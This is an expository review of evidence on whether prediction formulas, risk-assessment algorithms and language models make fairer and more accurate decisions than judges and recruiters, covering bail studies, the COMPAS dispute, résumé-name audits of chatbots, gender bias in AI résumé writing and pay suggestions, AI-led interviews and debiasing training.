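Researchers can test whether a model or a recruiter judges better by comparing the predictions of both with what happened later. They were already doing this with simple prediction formulas by the early 1950s, at first only to compare accuracy. Checking for social bias is harder because courts and employers rarely find out how the people they turned down would have done, and because different measures of unfair treatment can give opposite answers.

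### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas on questions such as which parolees would reoffend. In all but one, the formulas did about as well as the experts or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well.

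A formula has the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same facts. To measure how much this consistency matters, psychologists fitted formulas to experts' own past answers. Such a formula reproduces an expert's usual judgments, right or wrong, without the random variation, or noise. Robyn Dawes collected some results in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), measuring accuracy by the correlation with the true outcome. Clinicians who tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their test scores averaged 0.28. Formulas that copied them averaged 0.31, and a formula fitted to the correct diagnoses reached 0.46. Removing noise therefore accounted for 0.03 of the 0.18 gain, or about a sixth. When graduate students predicted other students' grades, the three figures were 0.33, 0.50 and 0.57, so removing noise accounted for about 70% of the gain.

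None of this removes social bias, because a formula that copies a biased recruiter copies the bias too.

Not every formula beats every person. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to score more than a million defendants, draws on more than 130 variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment behind this claim and also found that people and the algorithm were about equally accurate. But algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people didn't learn immediately whether each answer was right, and algorithms also did better when both had more information. Those conditions are closer to a courtroom, where a judge may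 wait weeks to see whether a defendant comes back.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

After an arrest in New York City, a judge usually takes only minutes to decide whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge is supposed to release most people while limiting the risk that they miss court or commit a new crime. This requires predicting what the defendant will do, and an algorithm could make that prediction from the charge and the criminal record.

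This question is hard to answer because the data are incomplete. If a judge jails someone, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, calls this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it is widespread well beyond criminal justice.

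Suppose a judge hears the cases of 100 defendants with identical records, releases the 60 whose families came to the hearing, and jails the other 40. Of the 60 released, 12 later miss court, which is 20%. If 20 of the 40 jailed would also have missed court, the true rate for people with this record is 32%. An algorithm trained only on the records and outcomes of the released defendants will predict 20% for everyone. The judge will then appear to have jailed 40 people for no good reason, because the algorithm's data doesn't include whose families came to the hearing.

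Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. New York's courts assign judges by rota, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 out of 100. Researchers can let the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. All 80 were actually released, so no one has to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. If 12 of them missed court, compared with 16 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

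This method can test only whom else to jail, not whether the algorithm would be right to release people whom even lenient judges jail. The study's best-known results come from a simulation that has to assume jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. In that simulation, the algorithm cut "crime", which here mainly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges had, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method of filling in missing outcomes rests on unverifiable assumptions, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

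Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to imitate the judges, and it too outperformed them. The factors that led judges to depart from their usual practice, such as a defendant's manner in court, apparently made their decisions worse overall.

The algorithm's effect on racial disparity depended on the rules the researchers gave it. Black and Hispanic people made up 82% of defendants and 89% of those whom the judges jailed. With no rule about race, the algorithm would have raised that 89% to about 90%, so better prediction did not reduce the disparity by itself. When the researchers made the algorithm jail each group in proportion to its share of defendants, crime still fell by about 23%, so removing the disparity sacrificed very little of the reduction in crime.

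### Are equally risky defendants treated alike?

Each group's share of the jail population is a crude measure of fairness, because the groups may differ in risk. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) compared how often New York judges released white and Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. They couldn't run a paired test, because researchers can't send invented defendants to a hearing.

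The researchers needed the average risk in each group, including the people in jail. If a judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among her releases would be the rate for the whole group. No such judge exists, so they extrapolated from real judges. For example, if judges who release 70% of a group see misconduct in 28% of the cases they release, those who release 80% see 30%, and those who release 90% see 32%, then a judge who released everyone would probably see 34%. With the real data, this method gave an average risk of about 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants.

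The judges had released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this difference was a gap between defendants who posed the same risk, and the rest reflected the difference in risk. At least 87% of the judges contributed to the gap, which was larger among strict judges and those who saw fewer Black defendants. The results of a further model showed signs of both prejudice and statistical discrimination.

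In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), the same economists applied this test to an algorithm. They trained it on the outcomes of released defendants, left out race, and set it to release 73% of people, as the judges had. It would have released white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than equally risky Black defendants. A simpler formula, modelled on a widely used risk tool, had a gap of 6.7 points. Both gaps were larger than the judges' 4.2 points, and the figures are comparable because the two studies use the same definition of discrimination and the same New York cases.

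There are two likely reasons. One is that the algorithm relies on facts such as previous convictions, which may be more common among Black defendants than among equally risky white ones if the police have watched Black neighbourhoods more closely. The other is noise in the judges' decisions, which makes them look fairer on this measure while making them worse. A judge who tossed a coin, for example, would have no racial gap. Arnold and colleagues found something similar in their study of judges. The judges assessed Black defendants' risk less precisely, which made the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been.

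In later work, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, traced the gap to its parts. For a formula that adds up weighted facts,

gap in scores = sum over all the facts of (difference in the fact between equally risky people × weight on the fact)

If Black defendants average half a conviction more than equally risky white defendants, and the formula adds three points of risk per conviction, convictions contribute 1.5 points to the gap in predicted risk between the two groups. The remedy is to subtract half a conviction from every Black defendant's count, adjust the other facts in the same way, and fit the formula again. This remedy removed a gap of 2.5 percentage points. It also cut the mean squared error by 12.1%, because the new formula corrected for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants.

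The corrected formula gives people with the same record different scores because of their race, which US law may treat as discrimination. The uncorrected formula may also be unlawful, because it gives Black defendants higher scores than white defendants even when they are no riskier. Arnold and colleagues consider the law on this unsettled.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation which found that errors in COMPAS scores disadvantaged Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters followed defendants for two years and counted anyone with a medium or high score as flagged. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had not flagged 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones.

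Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups. Among flagged defendants, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the tool was, if anything, slightly harsher on white defendants.

Both sets of figures are correct, and a little arithmetic shows why they can occur together. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend. The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *p* × *N* × true positive rate. These correct flags are a fraction PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who don't reoffend gives:

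false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

Now apply a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.6 to two groups of 100 people.

| | Half reoffend (*p* = 0.5) | A fifth reoffend (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Everyone flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Everyone who does not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
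| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the people it flags are equally likely to reoffend in both. But people who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the group with more reoffending.

In Broward County the rates of reoffending were closer, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. But COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white reoffenders. Together, these two differences made the false positive rate for Black defendants roughly twice the rate for white defendants.

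The formula counts people, so it applies to software and equally to a judge who jails defendants on a hunch or a recruiter who turns down applicants she expects to fail. If two groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, and prediction is imperfect, no decision-maker can give both groups the same PPV, true positive rate and false positive rate. A decision-maker with better information about the group where half reoffend could cut its false positive rate to 10% while still catching 30 of the 50 reoffenders. That would mean flagging only five people who would not reoffend, so the PPV would be 30/35, or 86%, compared with 60% in the other group. People in the other group could then complain that the court was jailing them on weaker evidence.

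The New York algorithm is a real case of this. The estimates that Arnold and colleagues published imply roughly the following.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would jail, among those who would have behaved | 15% | 17% |
| Algorithm would jail, among those who would have misbehaved | 35% | 51% |
| Would have misbehaved, among those it would jail | 55% | 70% |

About four-fifths of the 7.9-point gap comes from the middle row, where the algorithm is more lenient towards risky white defendants than risky Black ones. The top row shows only a small difference, so an investigator who looked only at false positives, as most discussion of COMPAS does, might have cleared the algorithm of bias. The bottom row suggests bias against white defendants, since 45% of those the algorithm would jail would have done nothing wrong, compared with 30% of the Black defendants.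 The figures in that row are uncertain, but the smaller difference among people it would release also suggests bias against white defendants.

The false positive rate is a harmless defendant's chance of being wrongly flagged, which is a strong reason to care about it. But it also depends on who else is in the group. If the police arrested another 50 people from the group where half reoffend, all of them plainly harmless, and the court flagged none of them, the false positive rate would drop from 40% to 20%, even though the 20 people wrongly flagged before would still be in jail.

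PPV is more useful to a judge deciding how much a flag should worry her. But it depends on the quality of the records, which show arrests rather than crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the 63% of flagged Black defendants who "reoffended" did nothing that would have got a white defendant arrested, and the apparent equality with the 59% for white defendants is false. The other measures have the same flaw, since they also divide people by whether the police rearrested them.

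A claim that an algorithm is less biased than a judge is incomplete unless it specifies how bias is measured. In New York, an algorithm could reduce both crime and racial disparity in jailing if it had to meet a target for each group, but an algorithm without such a target treated equally risky defendants less equally than the judges did. ProPublica's Florida figures don't show whether the algorithm was less biased than judges, because they include no data on judges. A false positive rate of 45% is bad, but the judges' rate might have been worse.

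### Screening résumés

Employers have selective labels too, since they learn only about the people they interview or hire. But an employer can let an algorithm make some of the decisions and see what happens, which courts seldom allow.

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) reports an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm to predict which candidates would pass its interviews. The algorithm's choices overrode those of experienced screeners in randomly selected cases, and the interviewers didn't know how each candidate had been chosen. Candidates whom the algorithm selected but the screeners rejected were 14% more likely to pass and get an offer than candidates whom both selected. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and more productive once they started work. The algorithm increased the hiring of women,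 racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

This is surprising, because the algorithm learned from the choices of the same kind of screeners. Cowgill explains it by saying that the screeners were noisy as well as biased. Suppose elite graduates pass the interview 30% of the time and other graduates 60%, but the screener prefers elite graduates. She sees 100 pairs, with one applicant of each kind, and picks one from each pair to interview. The data record who passed, and count anyone she didn't interview as not having passed.

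If her moods and distractions lead her to pick the other graduate in 40 of the 100 pairs, the data will contain 24 passes for other graduates and 18 for elite ones. An algorithm trained on these data will favour other graduates every time, so the bias disappears because her inconsistency produced enough evidence against it. If she is more consistent and picks the other graduate only 20 times, the data will contain 12 passes for other graduates and 24 for elite ones. The algorithm will then choose the elite graduate every time, which is worse than the screener, who chose correctly in 20 pairs. In this example, the algorithm corrects the bias if she picks the better candidate more than a third of the time, and entrenches it if she does so less often.

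Cowgill also found that an algorithm's weights are a poor guide to whom it helps. An algorithm can penalize inexperience and still get more inexperienced people hired, if the human screeners penalized it more. In the experiment, the algorithm's effects were often the opposite of what its weights suggested.

A company can design a hiring algorithm to try unfamiliar candidates on purpose, an approach known as exploration. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared two algorithms using applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The standard algorithm ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed, while the exploring one used the highest estimate of that chance consistent with the data.

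The standard algorithm might give two applicants the same 30% chance. The firm has interviewed hundreds of people from the first applicant's university, so her real chance probably lies between 28% and 32%. It has interviewed hardly anyone from the second's, so his could be anywhere from 15% to 45%. The exploring algorithm compares the tops of the two ranges, 32% and 45%, and selects him for an interview. If people from his university do badly, the range narrows and falls, and the algorithm stops choosing them. If they do well, the firm has found good candidates it used to overlook. A manager who gives up on a group after one bad hire doesn't gather enough evidence to learn how well its members do.

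| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard algorithm was three times as good as the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire, but it more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring algorithm kept most of the improvement and raised that share well above the recruiters' level, even when it had no information about race, ethnicity or sex. Both algorithms selected a larger share of women for interviews than the recruiters did.

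These results are estimates from past applications, since neither algorithm ran live. Li and colleagues used applicants who had been interviewed to estimate how similar applicants without an interview would have done. This is safer than in the bail studies, because the recruiters saw little beyond the résumé and never met the applicants. The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the strict recruiters evidently had no hidden insight. The measure of success is weaker, because being hired depends on the firm's own interviewers, who may also be prejudiced. The few available performance ratings and promotions gave no sign that the algorithms were choosing worse workers.

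Evidence from real hiring is still limited, but it mostly favours the algorithms. In a field experiment by Mallory Avery and co-authors, women were more likely to finish an application when they knew that AI would assess it, and showing evaluators the AI's scores closed a gender gap in their ratings. Using AI would have left the employer with fewer women only if the tool had been substantially biased against them.

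*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper, follows applicants into their later careers. An AI assessment tool predicted their success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters, and the recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the tool's did not. Later employment is a better test of such a tool than the approval of one firm's interviewers, because it doesn't depend on the opinions of people the tool might replace. But if many employers discriminate against a group, its members will have worse careers regardless of their ability, and a tool that predicts those careers accurately will give them lower scores.

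## Do language models discriminate less than human recruiters?

Researchers can check a hiring algorithm against what later happened to the people it chose. They can seldom do this with a language model, because people rarely compare its scores with outcomes. But they can test it with pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. Economists have run such tests on human employers for more than 20 years, so researchers can compare the models' results with human ones.

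### What employers do

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some had distinctively white names, such as Emily or Greg, and others distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha or Jamal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the callback rate for Black names as 6.5%, about 3.2 percentage points lower than for white names. That is about one callback for every 15 applications with a Black name, compared with one for every ten with a white name. The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

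Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a larger version of the experiment in 2022. They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest companies in the United States, and a Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points on average. When they compared only applications to the same employer for the same kind of job, the gap was 1.6 points.

Because each company received hundreds of applications, the economists could also compare companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women heard back about equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Replacing recruiters with a model that treated everyone alike would therefore help applicants a lot at some of these companies and very little at others.

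### What models do with the same pairs

Gao and colleagues copied this design to test 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name. Each model played a hiring manager who saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The researchers also compared men with women in the same way, using 13 of the models.

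| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points in favour of white names | 1.9 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.8 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point in favour of Black names | 2.1 points in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 points in favour of Black names | 0.2 points in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.4 points in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
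| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that favoured white names or men. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Most of the newer models had a smaller racial gap than large employers do, and in the opposite direction.

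Only the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to just the white applicant in 953 pairs and to just the Black applicant in 443, so

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

Among the newer models, the number of such pairs ranged from 547 (2% of the total) for Gemma-4-31B to 3,643 (15%) for the small Llama-3.1-8B. The models always gave their most probable answer, so the change of name, rather than chance, must have produced nearly all these differences. Even a model with no gap between the races rejected some people because of their names, but it did so equally often for each race.

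Gao and colleagues suggest that instruction training first pushed models past neutrality and later brought them closer to it, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend, and developers change much else between generations. The names may also have made the test too easy. They came from lists that Bertrand and Mullainathan and later Kline and his co-authors published, and the models' training data may well have included text linking these names to a famous experiment on discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues found that models could describe African Americans favourably and still penalise African American English, so a good result on names doesn't rule out bias against other signs of race.

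### How an average of zero can hide discrimination

*Automating inequality?*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, followed job applications from résumé writing to suggested salary. The economist Kenza Elass and three colleagues at Bocconi University had registered the plan two years earlier (Elass, 2024, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the main experiment used six language models to write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers randomly chose which sex to put in the instructions. Models then scored the applicants and suggested salaries.

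Men and women scored almost the same on average. But Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold at most 10% of the jobs. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they scored higher than men by about the same margin.

Suppose a model adds two marks to the score of any applicant whose sex is in the majority in an occupation. Women are then two marks behind men when they apply to be electricians and two marks ahead when they apply to be nurses, so the average gap over the two occupations is zero. That average doesn't help a woman who wants to be an electrician, because other women gain the marks in nursing. If 90 men and 10 women apply to be electricians, and 90 women and 10 men apply to be nurses, the model gives the bonus to 180 of the 200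 applicants, and the 20 who miss out are all trying to enter an occupation dominated by the other sex.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, comments on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He thinks these opposite gaps explain why earlier audits contradicted each other, and he wants auditors to examine each occupation separately. His explanation is plausible for sex, since an audit of mostly office jobs will get a different average from one of mostly building trades. The study didn't vary race.

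A gap of 2.7% can matter because many applicants may have marks close to the pass mark. On a mark of 75, 2.7% is about two marks. If 100 women apply, and two or three of them score at each mark just above the pass mark, taking two marks off every woman will push about five of them below it. In the study's simulation of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. That is more than twice the average racial gap among large employers, though the two figures measure different things.

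The models showed bias both when writing résumés and when scoring them. Changing only the stated sex on a finished résumé changed its score. The models also wrote different résumés for men and women. The résumés for women emphasized friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, a separate program correctly identified which sex a résumé had been written for 81% of the time.

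When told the applicant's sex, the models also suggested 1.6% less pay for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with an especially large real pay gap, the difference could reach about $186. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request may therefore unknowingly ask for less than a man would. When only the applicant's name indicated their sex, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 suggested more.

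Telling the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, but telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% in every occupation. Giving the models details of the applicant's education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped but didn't remove the bias in scoring. The study was conducted in English and was about the American labour market. No employer turned anyone down, so the study identifies ways models could disadvantage women but doesn't measure how many jobs women have lost.

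### Why other audits disagree

Some audits find that models disadvantage Black applicants, but the result can depend on the applicant's sex. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes a test of five models on about 361,000 invented résumés, in which the models favoured women and marked down Black men. Averages by race can hide this pattern. If a model gives white men 70, Black men 68, white women 72 and Black women 74, white and Black applicants both average 71, even though Black men have the lowest mark.

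Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports a simulation in which some systems discriminated significantly, again especially against Black men. These systems used retrieval, which converts the job description and each résumé into lists of numbers and ranks the résumés by how close their numbers are to the description's. Nobody asks the model for a decision, so training chatbots to answer questions about race carefully may do little to change the ranking. This could explain why the results differ from those of Gao and colleagues, though no experiment has compared the two methods on the same résumés and names.

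A model's preference can also depend on how the recruiter asks the question. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* discusses a study in which models chose between a man and a woman with matching qualifications. They picked the woman more often across a range of occupations, but rated men and women nearly equally when they saw each résumé alone. As in Havinga's test, forcing a choice may have magnified a slight preference. Some models also tended to choose the applicant listed first in the prompt, which an employer can address by asking twice with the order reversed.

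*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* cites a 2024 audit of ChatGPT by Louis Lippens that found more discrimination by ethnicity than by sex. The ethnic gap arose mainly in jobs with good conditions or those requiring stronger language skills. Bias by sex arose in jobs unusual for the applicant's sex, which matches the pattern in the PNAS study.

Models can also favour women in hiring and still suggest paying them less. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, on 120 real résumés. Women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with otherwise identical résumés, but most of the models recommended lower salaries for them. The overall pay gap was under three cents in the dollar, compared with 16 cents between full-time workers in the United States. The two gaps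 aren't directly comparable, because real men and women also differ in their jobs and experience, while the applicants in the test differed only in name or pronouns.

Age has received less attention than race and sex. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o 70 kinds of request, only a few of them about jobs, and varied who was asking. Both models favoured women, African Americans and the young. In English, GPT-4o's estimated average probability of saying yes to a typical request was about 88% for a 65-year-old white American man and 90.5% for a 25-year-old one. An employer who checked such a model only for race and sex bias would miss its bias against older people, the group it treated worst.

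### Can a callback be compared with an answer to a prompt?

The gap between two groups' pass rates depends on how many people pass overall. Suppose marks in both groups follow the same bell curve, and a recruiter or a model then deducts a tenth of a standard deviation from every mark in the second group.

| First group's pass rate | Second group's pass rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4% | 1.6 points | 0.84 |
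| 50% | 46.0% | 4.0 points | 0.92 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.9 points | 0.98 |

The penalty is the same in every row, but the gap in the middle row is more than twice as large as in any other. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study called back fewer than one applicant in ten. If a model says yes to half of its applicants and an employer calls back a tenth, and both have a gap of two points, the model is applying a smaller penalty.

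A model's pass rate depends on its instructions. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to explain their decisions, the models became 15% to 40% less likely to hire, depending on the rest of the prompt. Gao and colleagues instead asked for one-word answers and turned off reasoning in the models that had it. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that models that looked even-handed with simple prompts favoured Black and female applicants once the prompt included realistic details about the employer.

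The applicants also face different competition. An invented résumé sent to a company competes with real ones that the researchers never see, and the employer may have only one post to fill. A model in a paired test usually assesses one applicant at a time and can accept them all. An employer may also glance at a name and never open the résumé, as in the experiments on attention discrimination, and this neglect contributes to the gap in callback rates. A model is given the whole résumé, so testing it leaves out this form of discrimination.

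Unlike a model, a recruiter who chooses badly also has to work with the person they hired or explain the choice to a manager. This could make recruiters more careful about ability or more inclined to favour people who seem familiar, so it isn't clear which way it biases the comparison. Some large companies may also have used software to sort the applications, in which case the callbacks don't reflect human decisions alone.

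Finally, results from a prompted model may not apply to commercial hiring products. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used one prompt with an expert recruiter's persona for three white-collar jobs, and acknowledges that such a test doesn't reflect vendors' platforms or models tuned for hiring. The paper also tested competence, which matters because a model that gave everyone 70 would pass every paired test but be useless to the employer. Evidence about commercial products may come from the courts. In June 2026, Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't settle whether the tools discriminated.

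Given these differences, the direction of a gap is easier to compare than its size. The average large employer penalized applicants with distinctively Black names, and most recent models in simple paired tests did not. On this evidence, such a name is probably less likely to hurt an applicant when a recent chatbot does the first screening, though the results for retrieval systems show that this may not hold for every tool. The case for models is weaker on sex. Employers and models both treat men and women almost equally on average, but some companies favor men and others favor women, and models' preferences vary in the same way between occupations.

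### People and models on the same task

The best way to avoid these problems is to give people and models the same files and the same instructions, but few studies do this. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the study that comes closest, in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago gave language models a hiring game that people had already played. Players assigned candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and then learned whether each hire had worked out. Every candidate was equally likely to succeed in every job.

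People who hired a member of the Tufa group as a doctor and got bad feedback were unlikely to hire another Tufa as a doctor. They kept such beliefs well after the game had ended. The language models were even more likely than people to develop such biases. The groups don't exist, so the models can't have learned the biases from stereotypes in their training text. The biases must have come from how the models used the feedback.

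Denrell described the same mistake in people who avoid a group after one bad experience. A test with names on the first day of use would not reveal it. An employer who gives a model the results of its earlier choices, hoping to improve it, could give it a prejudice it didn't have before. But the game also removes a disadvantage that people have in real hiring, because players had no history with the invented groups and so brought no dislike or inherited stereotypes. The result shows that models can be worse than people at learning from a few cases, but they could still be less hostile to real minorities.

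### When AI conducts the interview

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested language models as interviewers in real hiring. They worked with a recruitment firm that was filling customer service jobs and had about 70,000 applicants. According to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, they randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI agent, and applicants knew when they were talking to AI. In both cases, human recruiters studied the transcript and recording and decided whom to hire.

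In the 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel report that AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still there after 30 days by 17%, compared with human interviews. The last figure is measured across all applicants, so it mostly reflects the larger number who started. If 100 people started after a human interview and 80 of them stayed for 30 days, the matching figures for AI would be 118 and about 94, so the share who stayed would be almost the same. The two groups were equally productive.

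Jabarian attributes this to the AI's greater consistency. The firm wanted every interview to cover 14 topics, and the AI covered more of them than the human interviewers did and varied less in its follow-up questions. Human interviewers get tired and run short of time, so some applicants never get the chance to mention what would have helped them.

Applicants interviewed by AI also reported less discrimination. Among those who answered a survey, about 3% of applicants interviewed by AI said they had experienced discrimination because of their sex, compared with about 6% of those interviewed by a person. Because applicants were randomly assigned, the type of interviewer probably caused the difference. The AI may have made fewer offensive remarks or asked fewer improper questions, or people may be slower to suspect a machine of discrimination. Applicants also can't see how a recruiter weighs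 their answers afterwards.

The experiment can't show that AI makes less prejudiced decisions, because people made all the decisions. They could hear each applicant's voice on the recording, so a recruiter who disliked women or a particular accent could act on that dislike whether a person or the AI had asked the questions. The rise in offers doesn't show whether the AI interviewer reduced discrimination either. Suppose 1,000 applicants, half of them women, received 100 offers after human interviews, with 50 going to each sex. A 12% rise would bring the total to 112, which could mean 56 offers for each sex, or 62 for men and 50 for women. To find out, researchers would have to compare the gap in offers between equally qualified men and women under each kind of interviewer.

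## How far can human bias be corrected?

An employer who finds that a recruiter's judgements are biased can try to change how the recruiter thinks, usually through training. Or the employer can change the hiring procedure, for example by setting the interview questions in advance or removing names from résumés.

### Training against cognitive bias

Early attempts to train people out of cognitive biases mostly failed, or worked only on the kind of problem people had practised. Even experts' skills can be narrow. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge, as Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) note in *Debiasing Decisions*.

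Morewedge and colleagues had more success with two detective games that each take about an hour. Players make decisions that tend to bring out particular biases. After each level, experts on screen explain the biases, and players learn how biased their choices were and do practice problems. Other people watched a 30-minute video that explained the same biases without practice or personal feedback. Everyone answered test questions before the training, straight after it, and two or three months later, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 (none biased) to 100 (all biased).

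| Training | Fall in bias straight after | Fall in bias at follow-up | Effect size, straight after and at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) | 1.68, 1.11 |
| First video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) | 0.69, 0.66 |
| Second game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) | 1.74, 1.16 |
| Second video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) | 1.75, 1.07 |

The first game and video covered confirmation bias, the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character, and the belief that one is less biased than others. The second game and video covered anchoring, judging by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does. The first game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it hadn't taught. But the experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from having taken similar tests before. About a fifth of the participants also didn't complete the follow-up.

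It is harder to show that training changes a decision when nobody has mentioned bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, with 290 graduate students at a French business school. The students played the first game either before or after an unannounced exercise in one of their ordinary classes, and nobody told them the two were connected. In the exercise, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to enter a race or withdraw. The prize money favoured racing, but a student who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

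Among the trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the untrained students, a relative drop of about 19% (some copies of the paper give 29%, which doesn't match these shares). The share was 56.8% among students trained 11 days earlier and 63.2% among those trained about seven weeks earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but the second group had only 57 students, too few to rule out that the effect faded somewhat.

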